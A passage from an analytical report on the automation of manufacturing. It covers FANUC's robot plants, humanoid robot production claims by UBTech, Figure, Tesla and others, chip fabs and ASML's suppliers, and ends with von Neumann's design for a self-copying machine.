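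| Castings and pressed parts for motors | Cast, unload, trim, inspect and measure | None |
| Amplifiers, which supply power to the motors | All steps, from fitting circuit boards and fans to testing | None |
| Motors | Much of the work, from fetching parts to packaging | None |
| Robots | Carry finished robots to the test area and test them | None, but FANUC does not say what assembles the robots |
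| Small machine tools | Assemble tool changers | Workers assemble spindles beside robots |
| Plastic-moulding machines | Share the assembly of heavy parts | Workers share the same jobs |

FANUC automates production most for small products made in large numbers, such as amplifiers and motors. It uses workers where the parts are heavy or the product is large. It is unclear how automated the assembly of the robot arms is, since FANUC describes only what happens to the arms afterwards.

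FANUC also makes some of the machines that make its parts. Its moulding machines produce plastic parts for its motors and controllers, and its robots load the machine tools that cut new robot parts. FANUC therefore has higher closure than a company that only does final assembly. Its list of plants includes none for reduction gears, bearings, magnets or chips, so it presumably buys those.

### The claim of 30 days without people

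Articles about automation often repeat the claim that FANUC's factory runs for a month with nobody there. A typical example, *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021) by the American trade association AMT, stated that FANUC had operated a lights-out factory since 2001, built about 50 robots every 24 hours and could run unsupervised for as long as 30 days.

The 2001 date comes from FANUC itself. Machine Design's *Barely There* dates the company's announcement to that year, and in it Jerry Perez, a manager at FANUC's American subsidiary, recalls that robots were making robots and motors at the time. The 30-day figure is less well sourced. The article attributes both it and the figure of 50 robots to "one estimate", without saying who made the estimate or which part of the factory it covered.

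The trade magazine Assembly gave a different figure in about 2019, reporting that the factory could run lights-out for up to 600 hours, or 25 days. It said people are there for routine maintenance and in case of problems, but do not assemble products or move parts. This makes the claim more plausible but changes its meaning, since a 25-day run during which technicians come in to service machines is not strictly lights-out.

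The figure of fifty robots a day is also out of date or covers only one plant. It amounts to about 1,500 a month, but when FANUC built its 750,000th robot, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) put the company's production at about 8,000 a month and its capacity at 11,000.

Jonathan Tilley of the consultancy McKinsey wrote that only four workers per shift supervised the robots at one FANUC plant in Oshino, where the company has its headquarters. That would be 12 people a day if the plant ran three shifts, but the figure may leave out maintenance crews and engineers who serve several plants.

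FANUC's own current claims are more modest than the popular account. Its European site describes "long hours of continuous unmanned machining", and its factory list specifies nights and weekends. A weekend run from Friday evening to Monday morning lasts about 60 hours, a tenth of the 600 that Assembly reported. *Global Automation Leader Fanuc Announces Production of 750,000th Robot*, a text FANUC supplied to Packaging World, still refers to "fully automated factories", which is hard to reconcile with the use of workers to assemble spindles. The evidence supports long unattended runs in machining, heavy automation of motors and electronics, and some human work in final assembly.

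Few companies copy even this much. Joe Gazzarato, an engineering director at FANUC, explained to Assembly that it can be hard to justify the cost of making a system run untouched for a long time, especially when a factory makes many product variants. Apple had this problem with the Macintosh plant it opened in California in 1984, where machines did more than 90 percent of the assembly. Jim Smith, a consultant who had argued against the plan, recalled that components quickly became smaller and the plant couldn't adjust. It closed in 1992. Humanoid robots are at a similar stage, with designs that change every year or two.

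### UBTech's factory in Liuzhou

UBTech started production on 12 September 2026 at a 14,000-square-metre plant in Liuzhou, southern China, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). The plant makes two-legged Walker S and wheeled Cruzr robots.

The humanoids there work in logistics. Global Times, a Chinese newspaper reporting the company's statement, lists their jobs as taking goods off pallets, stacking them, loading and carrying. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) adds that they use 3D cameras, refill parts bins and move items between stations. Driverless carts and forklifts do some of the transport.

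Final assembly uses other machines. Carts bring parts and dock at each station, and a worktable turns the unfinished robot so that every side is within reach. A station with both power-assist manipulators and collaborative robots still has a worker. The manipulators are lifting arms that carry the weight of a heavy part while a person steers it, and collaborative robots are arms designed to work safely next to people.

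Accounts of what that worker does differ. According to Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*, collaborative arms help workers drive screws and finish parts. Le Fil Robotique describes automated stations that drive more than 2,000 screws of about 50 types into each robot and record how tight each screw is. Both could be right if the worker positions a part and the arm then fastens it. Neither account covers cable routing, which gave Foxconn's arms so much trouble, and a robot with dozens of motors needs a lot of it.

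Khaama Press made a stronger claim, attributed to company officials, that robots with force and touch sensors pick up small components and install them precisely. UBTech's statement, as Global Times reported it, does not include this among the humanoids' tasks. The narrower account is more credible, because UBTech would have every reason to publicize it if its humanoids assembled other humanoids.

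The robots' speed is another reason to expect a limited role. UBTech said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

### What one robot every ten minutes means

UBTech says that the line can finish a humanoid every ten minutes and more than 10,000 a year. These figures are consistent, since 10,000 robots at that pace would take about 209 eight-hour shifts. Both describe capacity, and Xinhua, the state news agency, likewise calls the factory "capable of" producing 10,000 a year in *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026). A simulation in Siemens software confirmed the ten-minute pace, and the line had only just started when UBTech announced it.

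UBTech sells far fewer full-size humanoids than its new line could build. It sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but only 921 were full-size, Gasgoo reported. At ten minutes each, the line could build that many in less than four working weeks on a single shift. Those 921 robots brought in 590 million yuan, or about 640,000 yuan each. Selling 10,000 a year at that price would bring in 6.4 billion yuan, more than three times the company's 2025 revenue, which the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission put at 2 billion. UBTech will probably have to cut its prices to find that many buyers, and Khaama Press reported that some analysts doubt the world market could absorb 10,000 humanoids a year soon.

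UBTech's wording makes it easy to confuse capacity with production. In a post quoted by NDTV, the company celebrated going "from 1,000 to 10,000 units" in less than nine months. UBTech says it delivered more than 1,000 full-size robots in 2025, but it has not reported building 10,000. According to Shenzhen Government Online, the company had earlier planned a capacity of 5,000 in 2026 and 10,000 in 2027, so its stated capacity has reached the 2027 goal a year early.

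Running at full pace would also be demanding. Every robot undergoes more than four hours of tests, so at six robots an hour at least 24 would be under test at any moment. The automated warehouse holds 112 robots, less than 19 hours of output. Fastening the screws reliably would be harder still. If the stations failed on three screws in ten thousand, the rate that NVIDIA's busbar target implies, about 45 percent of robots with 2,000 screws would have at least one bad screw (1 − 0.9997^2000 ≈ 0.45). Machines that record the tightness of each screw can find these faults, but a person or another machine has to correct them.

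### Leju, Figure, Tesla and PrimeBOT

Other humanoid makers quote similar capacities, which imply very different working hours:

| Line | Claimed pace | Yearly capacity or goal | Running time this needs | Robots built, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBTech, Liuzhou | One in 10 minutes | 10,000 | 1,670 hours | No figure for the plant |
| Leju, Foshan | One in 30 minutes | 10,000 | 5,000 hours | No figure |
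| Figure, California | One an hour | 12,000 | 12,000 hours | More than 350 by April 2026 |
| Tesla, Fremont | No current pace | 1,000,000 | Not known | No figure |

Leju Robotics designs its robots, and Dongfang Precision, an equipment maker, builds them. Zhang (2026), in *China launches humanoid robot production line with 10,000-unit capacity*, placed the production line in Shenzhen, but the factory is in Foshan, also in southern China. Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China* lists 24 assembly stages and 77 inspection steps. At the claimed pace of one robot every 30 minutes, the line would have to run 20 hours a day, 250 days a year, to make 10,000 robots.

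The companies claim that 92 percent of "key processes" are automated, but People's Daily Online's *Automated humanoids production line in place*, which reported the figure, doesn't define a key process. The figure would fit 22 of the 24 stages, but a stage could count as automated if a machine takes part in it. People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026), an account of a factory visit, suggests that people may still work at stages counted as automated. Technicians work closely with automated equipment at the stations that assemble arms, legs, torsos and heads. Workers fetch parts from cabinets that weigh and count what they take, and driverless carts then bring the parts to the stations.

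People also handle the last tests. At Foshan, technicians give each robot a firm push to check its balance. At another 10,000-robot-a-year plant, in Beijing, workers assist a robot on a safety rope as it walks up and down a ten-metre track, according to 人民網日本語版's *北京・天津・河北初の年間1万台規模エンボディドAIロボット・スーパー工場を訪ねる* (2026).

Figure, an American company, has published the most detailed production data. In April 2026 it announced that its BotQ factory had increased production from one robot a day to one an hour within 120 days. According to OhmyNews' *휴머노이드 로봇, 하루 1대 생산에서 시간당 1대로... 경쟁 본격화*, the line has more than 150 connected workstations, and over 80 percent of robots pass final assembly the first time. The battery line's first-pass rate is 99.3 percent. These are the company's own figures, but its disclosure that up to a fifth of its robots need more work makes them somewhat more credible.

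The headline increase of 24 times is misleading, however. DonanımHaber's *Figure AI, saat başı 1 insansı robot üretmeye başladı* reported that Figure planned to build 55 robots that week, which would take 55 hours at one robot an hour. That is about eight times the earlier output if the factory had built one robot every day of the week. At 55 a week, the factory would build 2,860 robots a year. Reaching 12,000 a year would take about 231 a week. Even running day and night at one robot an hour, the factory would build only 8,760 a year. Figure's plan to build 100,000 robots over four years would require an average of 25,000 a year, more than twice the 12,000 capacity. The reports do not say that Figure's robots assemble one another.

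Tesla's planned line is the largest, but it has the least evidence of output. The company removed its Model S and Model X assembly lines at Fremont, California, to make room for the Optimus humanoid. Its October 2026 update, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026), describes the "first production-quality bots we've built" but does not give the number built. Tesla Mag's *Optimus*, a running file on the project, confirmed in November that Tesla had not published one. The first units will go to an internal training programme to learn simple factory tasks, according to Habertürk's *Tesla Optimus insansı robotu Fremont fabrikasında üretime başladı*. Optimus robots may therefore eventually work on their own production line, but Tesla has not shown them doing so.

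Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wants the company to build 20,000 robots a week, or one every 30 seconds around the clock. He said this would take at least a year, and customers outside Tesla should get their first robots around the end of 2027. There is reason for caution, since Tesla had earlier planned about 10,000 robots for 2025 and 120,000 for 2026, according to OhmyNews.

PrimeBOT, another Chinese company, reports a faster rise in capacity than Figure. Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026) reports that PrimeBOT had built 10,000 humanoids by mid-November 2026 and could build 240 a day, up from ten a day 37 days earlier. It also reports that the second 5,000 took two weeks. That would require 357 a day, well above the stated capacity, so PrimeBOT probably has other lines or one of the figures is wrong. The total is also a poor measure of industrial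 use because it doesn't distinguish between large and small robots.

### Why robots carry parts before they join them

UBTech's division of labour is common. A year earlier, wheeled robots from AgiBot, a Shanghai company, moved more than 800 boxes a shift between assembly stations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025).

Precision explains much of this. A box can usually be a centimetre out of place on a shelf without causing trouble. Leju says it keeps errors below 0.02 millimetres when assembling its most precise transmission parts, a tolerance 500 times stricter. According to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), walking, navigating and route planning are becoming mature skills, but repeatedly grasping, turning and assembling objects is still difficult.

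Slow robots are also more useful for carrying parts than for final assembly. A humanoid at half human efficiency might take four minutes to restock a station that a person restocks in two, but assembly can continue as long as the station holds a few minutes' worth of parts. If the same robot takes 20 minutes to fit a leg that a person fits in ten, the line needs a second station to keep its pace.

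Mistakes in moving boxes also do less damage than mistakes in assembly. A robot can pick up a dropped box and try again, but a screw that goes in crooked can ruin the thread of an expensive part. The same boxes can also be used for every robot model, while each new model has different parts to join. Li Deping, an AI researcher at Jinan University, told People's Daily Online that each humanoid model needs its own calibration of movement and force because the industry has no common standards for components.

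Robots can do well at a single repeated task. The maker of the G2, a robot for electronics factories, told Xinhua that one machine completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. If each task carried the same risk of error, that risk was below about 0.13 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But Lou Lingtong, general manager of the sewing-robot company Aitu, said that humanoids cannot yet run a whole production flow without people. He expects companies to test them on individual processes until 2028 before they start combining many tasks.

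It is less clear that humanoids should carry parts at all. Conveyors and driverless carts already move most parts in modern factories, and UBTech uses its humanoids mainly for the remaining transfers between pallets, shelves and carts. A factory with standard bins and automatic loaders would leave fewer of these transfers to humanoids. FANUC's stationary arms, which load machine tools and assemble amplifiers, contribute more to making robots than UBTech's humanoids do.

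### Where the components come from

Final assembly is only part of the work of making a robot. An engineer at Shougang Zhixin, a Chinese steel company, told People's Daily Online that a humanoid typically contains 40 to 50 motors. Each motor needs thin sheets of electrical steel, which strengthens its magnetic field. The company estimates that 10,000 humanoids need about 100 tonnes of this steel, or about ten kilograms each.

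China made 19.63 million tonnes of electrical steel in 2025, so the difficulty is quality rather than quantity. Shougang Zhixin needed more than 600 trial formulations and over ten rounds of industrial testing within a year to develop a sheet 0.2 millimetres thick for robot motors. To make its own electrical steel, a robot factory would have to reproduce this kind of metallurgical work in addition to a steel mill.

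Magnets are a more immediate constraint. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) reports that Tesla has started series production of its Optimus humanoid robots in California, but lists Chinese limits on exports of rare-earth magnets among the project's unsolved problems, along with the robot's hands. It adds that Tesla still has to get about 10,000 components and production parts working. With so many parts, even a very reliable supply can hold up a line. If each of 10,000 parts is available on 99.99 percent of days and shortages are independent, all of them are available on only 37 percent of days. A factory can get through short interruptions by keeping stocks, but not through a long export ban.

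Companies differ in how many of their robots' parts they make themselves. Figure produces its main components in-house, and by April 2026 it had made more than 9,000 actuators, the motor units that drive a robot's joints. That is about 26 for each of 350 robots, so it may buy some smaller motors or count them separately. UBTech is more open about its dependence on other companies. Pang Jianxin, a vice-president, told Global Times that mass-producing complex components without the Chinese supply chain would be extremely difficult unless UBTech gave up its cost advantages.

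Making components cheaply can also move difficult work elsewhere. Figure's previous robot used many parts cut by machine tools. For the current one, the company switched to injection moulding and die casting, which force plastic or metal into a mould. El Español's *Estados Unidos marca las normas* (2026) reports that parts which used to take a week now take less than 20 seconds. That time presumably excludes making the moulds, which also requires precise machining. Moulding and casting save a lot of work at 10,000 robots a year, but they make each redesign more expensive because a new shape needs a new mould.

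Some components still depend on manual sewing. People's Daily Online describes Lei Wen, a worker in a Shanghai garment workshop, sewing a humanoid robot's protective covering. Aitu's robots separate pieces of a single type of fabric correctly 97 percent of the time, but their trials cover only narrow jobs such as loading a sewing machine.

Humanoid robots might help make chips for later humanoids. According to MERICS, the American chipmaker Texas Instruments has bought UBTech's Walker S2 robots for its plants, and UBTech uses Texas Instruments components in its robots. So far, however, partnerships of this kind have been limited to pilots and tests.

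### Jobs that people keep

- Performing steps. FANUC's machines cut metal and assemble amplifiers with little or no help, but workers still assemble some larger products with robots. At UBTech and Leju, people work alongside machines in final assembly, and suppliers add a great deal of human labour that the factories' own figures leave out.
- Watching. FANUC monitors machine tools and robots electronically, and Tilley's figure of four workers per shift suggests how few supervisors one plant may need. UBTech and Leju use software to track parts and record test results, while technicians check how finished robots move.
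- Recovering from failures. FANUC's cells repeat a failed camera search by themselves, but people deal with problems that retries cannot solve. At Figure, up to one robot in five needs further work after final assembly.
- Maintaining machines. People service FANUC's equipment even during its longest lights-out runs. Xiong Rong, a robotics researcher at Zhejiang University, expects wider use of humanoids to create more jobs in maintenance and debugging.
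- Engineering and direction. People design the robots and their moulds, plan the lines and calibrate each new model. UBTech's engineers used a simulated factory to find bottlenecks before they built the real one, and they still have to decide how many robots to make for a market that has yet to order 10,000.

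## Chip factories and the machines inside them

The plants that make the chips for robots and servers are more automated than the lines that assemble the finished machines. In an advanced wafer plant, or fab, machines do nearly all the processing and carry the wafers from one step to the next. People install and repair those machines, find out why chips fail and develop new processes. Other factories build the chip-making machines, slowly and with a lot of human labour.

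### A wafer's route through the plant

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 30 centimetres across in advanced plants. Turning one into finished chips can take six months and hundreds of steps, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the 2025 annual report of the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The plant builds up the chips in layers and repeats much the same steps for each one:

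1. A machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer.
2. Another coats the film with photoresist, a liquid that reacts to light.
3. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist.
4. Baking and developing fix the pattern.
5. Reactive gases etch away the film wherever the photoresist does not protect it.
6. For some layers, a machine fires charged atoms into the wafer to change how it conducts electricity.
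7. A last machine strips off the remaining photoresist.

People rarely touch the wafers, since skin and clothing shed particles that can ruin a chip. Wafers travel in sealed carriers, usually 25 at a time. Vehicles on overhead tracks lower each carrier onto a machine's loading port. The machine opens the carrier, and a small robot inside the machine takes out each wafer and later puts it back.

Carrying the wafers by hand would take many people. A plant that starts 50,000 wafers a month fills 2,000 carriers. If each carrier makes 500 trips between machines, that is a million trips a month, or 23 a minute, day and night. At five minutes a trip, the plant would need about 350 people a day, each working an eight-hour shift, just to move carriers. If each wafer stays three months, the plant holds 6,000 carriers at a time.

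Software decides which carrier goes to which machine next. Wafers return to the same kinds of machine for every layer, so carriers at very different stages need the same machine at the same time, and the software cannot just take them in order of arrival. Some steps have to follow the previous one within a set time, before a clean surface starts to react with the air. A carrier with 30 minutes left on such a limit should go ahead of one that has waited two hours but has no limit. A scheduling mistake is expensive at the lithography stage, where ASML's current standard model for advanced chips processes 220 wafers an hour and so needs a new carrier about every seven minutes.

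TSMC's transport system connects several of its largest plants and works with mobile robots, according to TSMC's *Agile and Intelligent Operations*. The company's 2024 annual report describes the system in almost the same words, so this is established practice. TSMC's description omits the number of trips, machines and staff per plant, which makes it hard to say how much human work each wafer still needs.

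### How the plant corrects its own errors

Chip plants also automate much of their quality control. After the lithography machine prints a layer, a measuring machine checks whether it lines up with the one below. If the new layer sits two nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) too far to the left, software calculates a correction and the lithography machine prints the next wafers two nanometres further to the right. The error usually varies across the wafer, but lithography is the one step that treats each chip separately, so the machine can correct each chip by a different amount. ASML says that a temperature change of even a thousandth of a degree can matter.

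This kind of loop works when engineers already know what can go wrong and which setting corrects it. It cannot correct a defect with an unknown cause, such as a contaminated chemical or a flaking part inside a machine. Finding those causes is the job of yield engineers. A simple model relates yield, here the share of working chips on a wafer, to defects:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the area of the chip and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. A large AI processor of eight square centimetres has a yield of 45 percent at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. Halving the defects raises the yield to 67 percent, so the same machines produce almost 50 percent more good chips.

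Gains like this are valuable because new plants take years to build. Doh Seung-yong, head of digital transformation at the South Korean memory maker SK hynix, said in March 2026 that chip manufacturing could not expand as fast as demand for AI. The company therefore has to build new plants and get more out of existing ones (The Korea Times, 2026).

Software can do part of the work of tracing defects to a faulty machine. Suppose a process has 500 steps and the plant has five interchangeable machines for each. If one machine is faulty, all the bad carriers will have gone through it. But with only five bad carriers, chance alone would produce about 0.8 steps at which all five used the same machine (500 × 0.2^4), so engineers could easily blame the wrong one. With ten bad carriers, the expected number falls below one in a thousand. Statistics therefore work well in a mature plant with thousands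 of wafers, but help less with a new process, where engineers have few wafers and several problems at once.

Better inspection helps those engineers find defects sooner. ASML's newest electron-beam inspection machine scans a wafer with 25 beams instead of one, and the company says it can reveal defects up to six weeks earlier than electrical tests at the end of production. Someone still has to work out what caused the defect and decide whether to stop a machine.

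### Repairs and new processes

Chip-making machines need frequent maintenance because the processes they run wear them out. The gases that etch a wafer also attack the chamber around it, and deposits build up on the walls until they flake off. To service a chamber, a technician typically flushes out the gas, lets in air and opens the lid. The technician then cleans the walls, replaces worn rings and seals, pumps out the air and checks for leaks. Production resumes only after test wafers show the right results.

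A plant with 1,000 machines that each need one unplanned repair a month would have about 33 repairs a day, in addition to scheduled servicing. The repairs also vary, so a robot that could replace a ring in one chamber might be unable to fix a failed pump or realign a laser.

Suppliers do a significant part of the work of servicing chipmaking machines. ASML has about 10,000 customer-support employees for its thousands of systems installed worldwide. If there are 5,000 systems, that is two people for each, not counting the chipmakers' own technicians. The company also employs second-line engineers, who typically take over when the first on-site team cannot solve a problem. AI software helps support staff diagnose machines and service them before they fail.

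Samsung, the South Korean chip and electronics maker, has similar plans on a larger scale. In 2025, NVIDIA announced that Samsung would use more than 50,000 GPUs in chip manufacturing, partly for predictive maintenance. This uses sensor readings, such as a pump's vibration, to estimate when a part will fail. It can replace a technician's regular checks and prevent sudden stops, but a technician still has to change the pump.

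Much of this work depends on experience, as older machines show. ASML introduced its PAS 5500 lithography system in the early 1990s, and nearly all are still in use. To keep them running until at least 2035, ASML has had to redesign obsolete electronics, recover documentation and reverse-engineer its own product, partly because the engineers who knew the system are retiring. An AI system that took over maintenance would also need their knowledge, some of which was evidently never written down in a usable form.

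People also develop each new generation of chips. They choose the materials, set the temperature, pressure and timing of each step, and run trial wafers until the yield is high enough to sell the chips. Simulation shortens this process. ASML's software predicts how light will distort a pattern and calculates settings to compensate, increasingly with the help of machine learning. Engineers therefore already use AI chips to help make their successors, but they choose the goals and check the results on real wafers.

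### Plans for autonomous plants by 2030

SK hynix wants to have an "autonomous fab" by 2030. Doh did not say where it would be. "Autonomous" could describe a plant where software makes the production decisions and technicians still do the repairs, or one that needs almost nobody on site.

The work reported so far concerns software. SK Telecom, a company in the same group, has built a digital twin of SK hynix's plants, a virtual copy in which engineers can test a new layout or process before changing the real plant. It completed a trial in 2025 and will introduce the system in stages, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SK Telecom applies digital twins to SK Hynix semiconductor fabs*. NVIDIA, whose software the twin uses, says it can also help plan the movements of mobile robots. Samsung and TSMC adopted similar twins first, as Buntz (2026) points out in *SK Telecom puts SK hynix fabs into an NVIDIA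 Omniverse twin*.

A digital twin can show that a new machine would cause congestion on the overhead tracks. This saves engineering time and makes better use of the plant, but it does not provide a robot that can open a chamber.

Samsung (2026) has also set a 2030 deadline, for turning all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" with AI agents working in logistics, production and quality control. It also wants to introduce humanoid robots on its production lines in phases (IANS, *Samsung Electronics to shift to AI-driven autonomous factories by 2030*, 2026). The plan covers the whole company, so Samsung could put its first humanoids in a phone factory and still be on schedule. A phone line would be an easier place to start, because a chip plant would need robots that shed almost no particles, and overhead vehicles there already do the carrying that humanoids do at UBTech.

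No chipmaker appears to have published a success rate for humanoids doing routine work in a wafer plant, not even Texas Instruments, which has bought some from UBTech. The robots proven to be important in chip plants are the overhead vehicles, the mobile robots that work with them and the small arms inside the machines.

### How an EUV machine works

The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and ASML is the only company that makes machines for it. According to Intel, a powerful laser heats a droplet of tin to almost 220,000 degrees Celsius, and the tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The light reflects off a mask that carries the circuit pattern, then a series of extremely accurate mirrors shrinks the image and focuses it on the wafer.

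The smallest feature that the machine can print follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus, and k₁ stands for everything else in the process that affects sharpness. Standard EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33, and the newer "High NA" machines have 0.55. ASML has printed lines of 10 nanometres with a High NA machine, which implies a k₁ of about 0.41. With the same k₁, a standard machine could print lines no finer than about 17 nanometres. The larger aperture shrinks features by a factor of 1.7, so nearly three times as many fit in the same area.

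The improvement depends almost entirely on the optics, which makes the company that supplies them very hard to replace.

### Nine hundred suppliers and one maker of mirrors

ASML buys about 80 percent of its bill of materials, the list of parts in its products, from other companies. It has roughly 900 suppliers of parts and modules. ASML does not say whether the 80 percent refers to the value or the number of parts, but its closure would be low by either measure. ASML designs its machines, assembles the modules and makes them work as one system.

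Many parts of ASML's machines have only one supplier, because a second would be too expensive for such specialised components. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is the only source of the lenses, mirrors and other critical optics, and its capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML warns that it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business" if Zeiss stopped deliveries for a long time.

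Makers of chip-manufacturing equipment also depend on suppliers. ASML's machines contain rare-earth magnets, and the company began preparing for Chinese export limits on them in early 2024. China introduced new limits in 2025, then suspended them until 10 November 2026 under a trade agreement with the United States. ASML's machines also contain chips, so a chip plant depends on equipment that contains chips from other plants.

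### Shipping and installing a machine

ASML assembles and tests its systems in cleanrooms in Europe, Asia and the United States, then takes them apart for shipping. The first commercial High NA machine went to Intel's research plant in Oregon. It weighed more than 150 tonnes and travelled in over 250 crates, packed into 43 freight containers. Several cargo planes flew them to Seattle, and 20 trucks took them on to Oregon.

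Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* put the machine's price at 380 million dollars and reported that 250 engineers from ASML and Intel would need about six months to install it. They finished assembly sooner. ASML shipped the first modules in December 2023 (Middleton, 2024, *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography*), and Intel announced in April 2024 that assembly was complete. Calibration began after that.

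If all 250 engineers had worked full-time, the installation would have taken 83 person-years over four months, or 125 over the original six. Both figures are probably too high, since many specialists would have been needed only for certain stages. This was also the first machine of its kind, and later ones should take less effort to install. Even so, the next model, which ASML first shipped in early April 2025, took several months to reach its full specification at a customer's site.

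A new plant also needs hundreds of other machines. Manufacturing Dive reported that TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona plant and planned to start installing equipment later in 2026. Mass production should begin in the second half of 2027, according to mashdigi's *TSMC's revenue exceeded one trillion NT dollars in the fourth quarter*. The building was ready by early 2026, so filling it with working machines takes about a year and a half or more, even though TSMC has brought the schedule forward to meet demand.

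### Why an automated plant can depend on hand-built machines

ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV systems in 2025 (44 standard and four High NA), or less than one a week. Foxconn may need tens of thousands of compute trays a week. A robot on the tray line can repeat a step thousands of times a day, so even a small saving per tray pays for a lot of engineering. A robot that fitted one module to an EUV machine would do so about once a week, and ASML might change the module before the savings had covered the robot's cost. NVIDIA has the same problem on a smaller scale with its tester trays.

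ASML says its employees build and maintain its systems. It uses AI to plan a better order for the phases of production. The company had more than 44,000 employees in 2025. About 16,000 worked in research and development and 10,000 in customer support, which leaves roughly 18,000 for manufacturing, purchasing and administration. ASML sold 535 systems of all kinds that year, so this is about 34 person-years per system. An EUV machine must take far more, because the 535 include much simpler systems. The figures also exclude suppliers' workers.

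This labour hardly shows up in a chip plant's own figures because each machine processes so many wafers. A High NA machine that exposes 175 wafers an hour for 8,000 hours a year would expose 28 million wafers in 20 years. If installing it took 125 person-years of 1,800 hours each, that would be 29 seconds of human work per exposure. Twenty years is a reasonable life for a lithography machine, since ASML says that about 95 percent of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

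A plant could therefore run with very little labour per wafer and still depend on thousands of people elsewhere to expand. If the chip industry only replaced old machines, it would need few new ones each year, but if it doubled its capacity quickly, toolmakers would have to grow just as fast.

ASML (2026) expects capacity for around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and plans to add 30 percent in 2027. That would bring capacity to about 85, nearly twice the number it sold in 2025. ASML lists new production space, permits, suppliers' investments and hiring among the obstacles to growth. Engineers with the right skills are scarce, other industries seldom train them, and newcomers need longer to learn as the machines become more complex.

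### Memory and packaging

An AI processor also needs fast memory, which manufacturers build as stacks of thin memory chips with vertical connections running through them. Memory plants use the same basic steps as processor plants and increasingly the same EUV machines. Stacking adds another source of defects. If each chip in a 12-chip stack joins correctly 99 percent of the time, only about 89 percent of the stacks are good. Manufacturers test the chips before stacking them so that a bad chip does not ruin a stack of good ones.

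Advanced packaging then connects the memory stacks to the processors on a shared base. Machines must place these parts because people cannot align thousands of microscopic contacts by hand. In 2025 ASML shipped its first lithography machine designed for this stage, which it says is up to four times as productive as existing equipment. Packaging used to be simpler than making wafers, but it now needs some of the same expensive machines and the same kinds of specialists.

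### Materials with few suppliers

A chip plant cannot make up for a missing material by having more robots. Several materials come from a handful of companies or one region, because few deposits are pure enough or few manufacturers have mastered the chemistry:

| Material | Use in chip-making | Where supply is concentrated | An interruption or threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-pure quartz | Crucibles for melting silicon before it becomes wafers | Spruce Pine, North Carolina | Hurricane Helene stopped the mines in September 2024 |
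| Photoresist | Records the circuit pattern on the wafer | Japan | Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea in 2019 |
| Neon | Lasers in older types of lithography machine | Ukraine supplied a large share before 2022 | Russia's invasion stopped production at major plants |
| Rare-earth magnets | Precise motors in lithography machines | China | China announced new export limits in 2025 |

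None of these events shut down the chip industry, because companies had stockpiles, found other sources or used less. In each case people had to find the substitute. Replacing a photoresist is especially slow because even a small change in its chemistry can alter the printed pattern, so engineers have to test the new product on trial wafers before using it in production.

A chip factory often uses only small quantities of a material relative to the value of its chips, but a factory that has everything else can still stop for lack of a few litres of photoresist.

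### Jobs that people keep

- Performing steps. Machines process, carry and measure the wafers. People do most of the work of assembling, shipping and installing the chip-making machines.
- Watching. Sensors and software monitor the machines and adjust many settings on their own. SK hynix and Samsung plan to hand over more of these decisions by 2030, but engineers still deal with unfamiliar problems.
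- Recovering from failures. Technicians repair stopped machines, with help from the suppliers' specialists in difficult cases. Yield engineers find out why chips fail.
- Maintaining machines. People clean chambers and replace worn parts, and software increasingly tells them when to do it. They also upgrade machines that are already in the plant.
- Engineering and direction. People develop the chips, the processes and the next generation of machines. They also choose where to build new plants and find other suppliers when a material runs short.

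## Machines designed to copy themselves

Nobody designed the chip plants, robot factories or server lines to build more factories, so they provide little evidence of how much of a factory machines could reproduce. A small research field has studied that question since the 1940s. Mathematicians have proved that a machine can in principle copy itself, a NASA study team designed a self-copying factory for the Moon, and university groups have built small machines that carry out part of the copying process. Some of these machines can assemble copies of themselves from ready-made modules, but none has made a complete working copy from raw materials.

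### Von Neumann's constructor

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the published record of the NASA study, recounts two common objections he had to answer. One is that a machine can only build something simpler than itself. The other is that a self-copying machine would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

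Von Neumann's solution has four parts:

- The constructor (A) follows a description and builds the machine it describes.
- The copier (B) duplicates a description without following it.
- The controller (C) runs the constructor, then the copier, puts the new description into the new machine and switches it on.
- The description, φ(X), contains the instructions for building a machine X.

If the machine's description covers A, B and C, the result is a second complete machine:

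(A + B + C) with φ(A + B + C) → another (A + B + C) with φ(A + B + C)

The machine has to follow the description to build a new machine, and copy it so that the new machine can reproduce too. The description doesn't have to describe itself, which would lead to an endless regress, because the copier treats it as a string of symbols, much as a photocopier treats a page. Living cells also use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it in a separate process.

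Von Neumann imagined a physical self-copying machine that moves around in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against its instructions, and throws it back if it is not the one needed. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011), a paper about a self-copying 3D printer, cites an estimate of 32,000 parts for the chassis of von Neumann's machine. If the sea held 100 kinds of part in equal numbers, the machine would need about 3.2 million picks to find them all.

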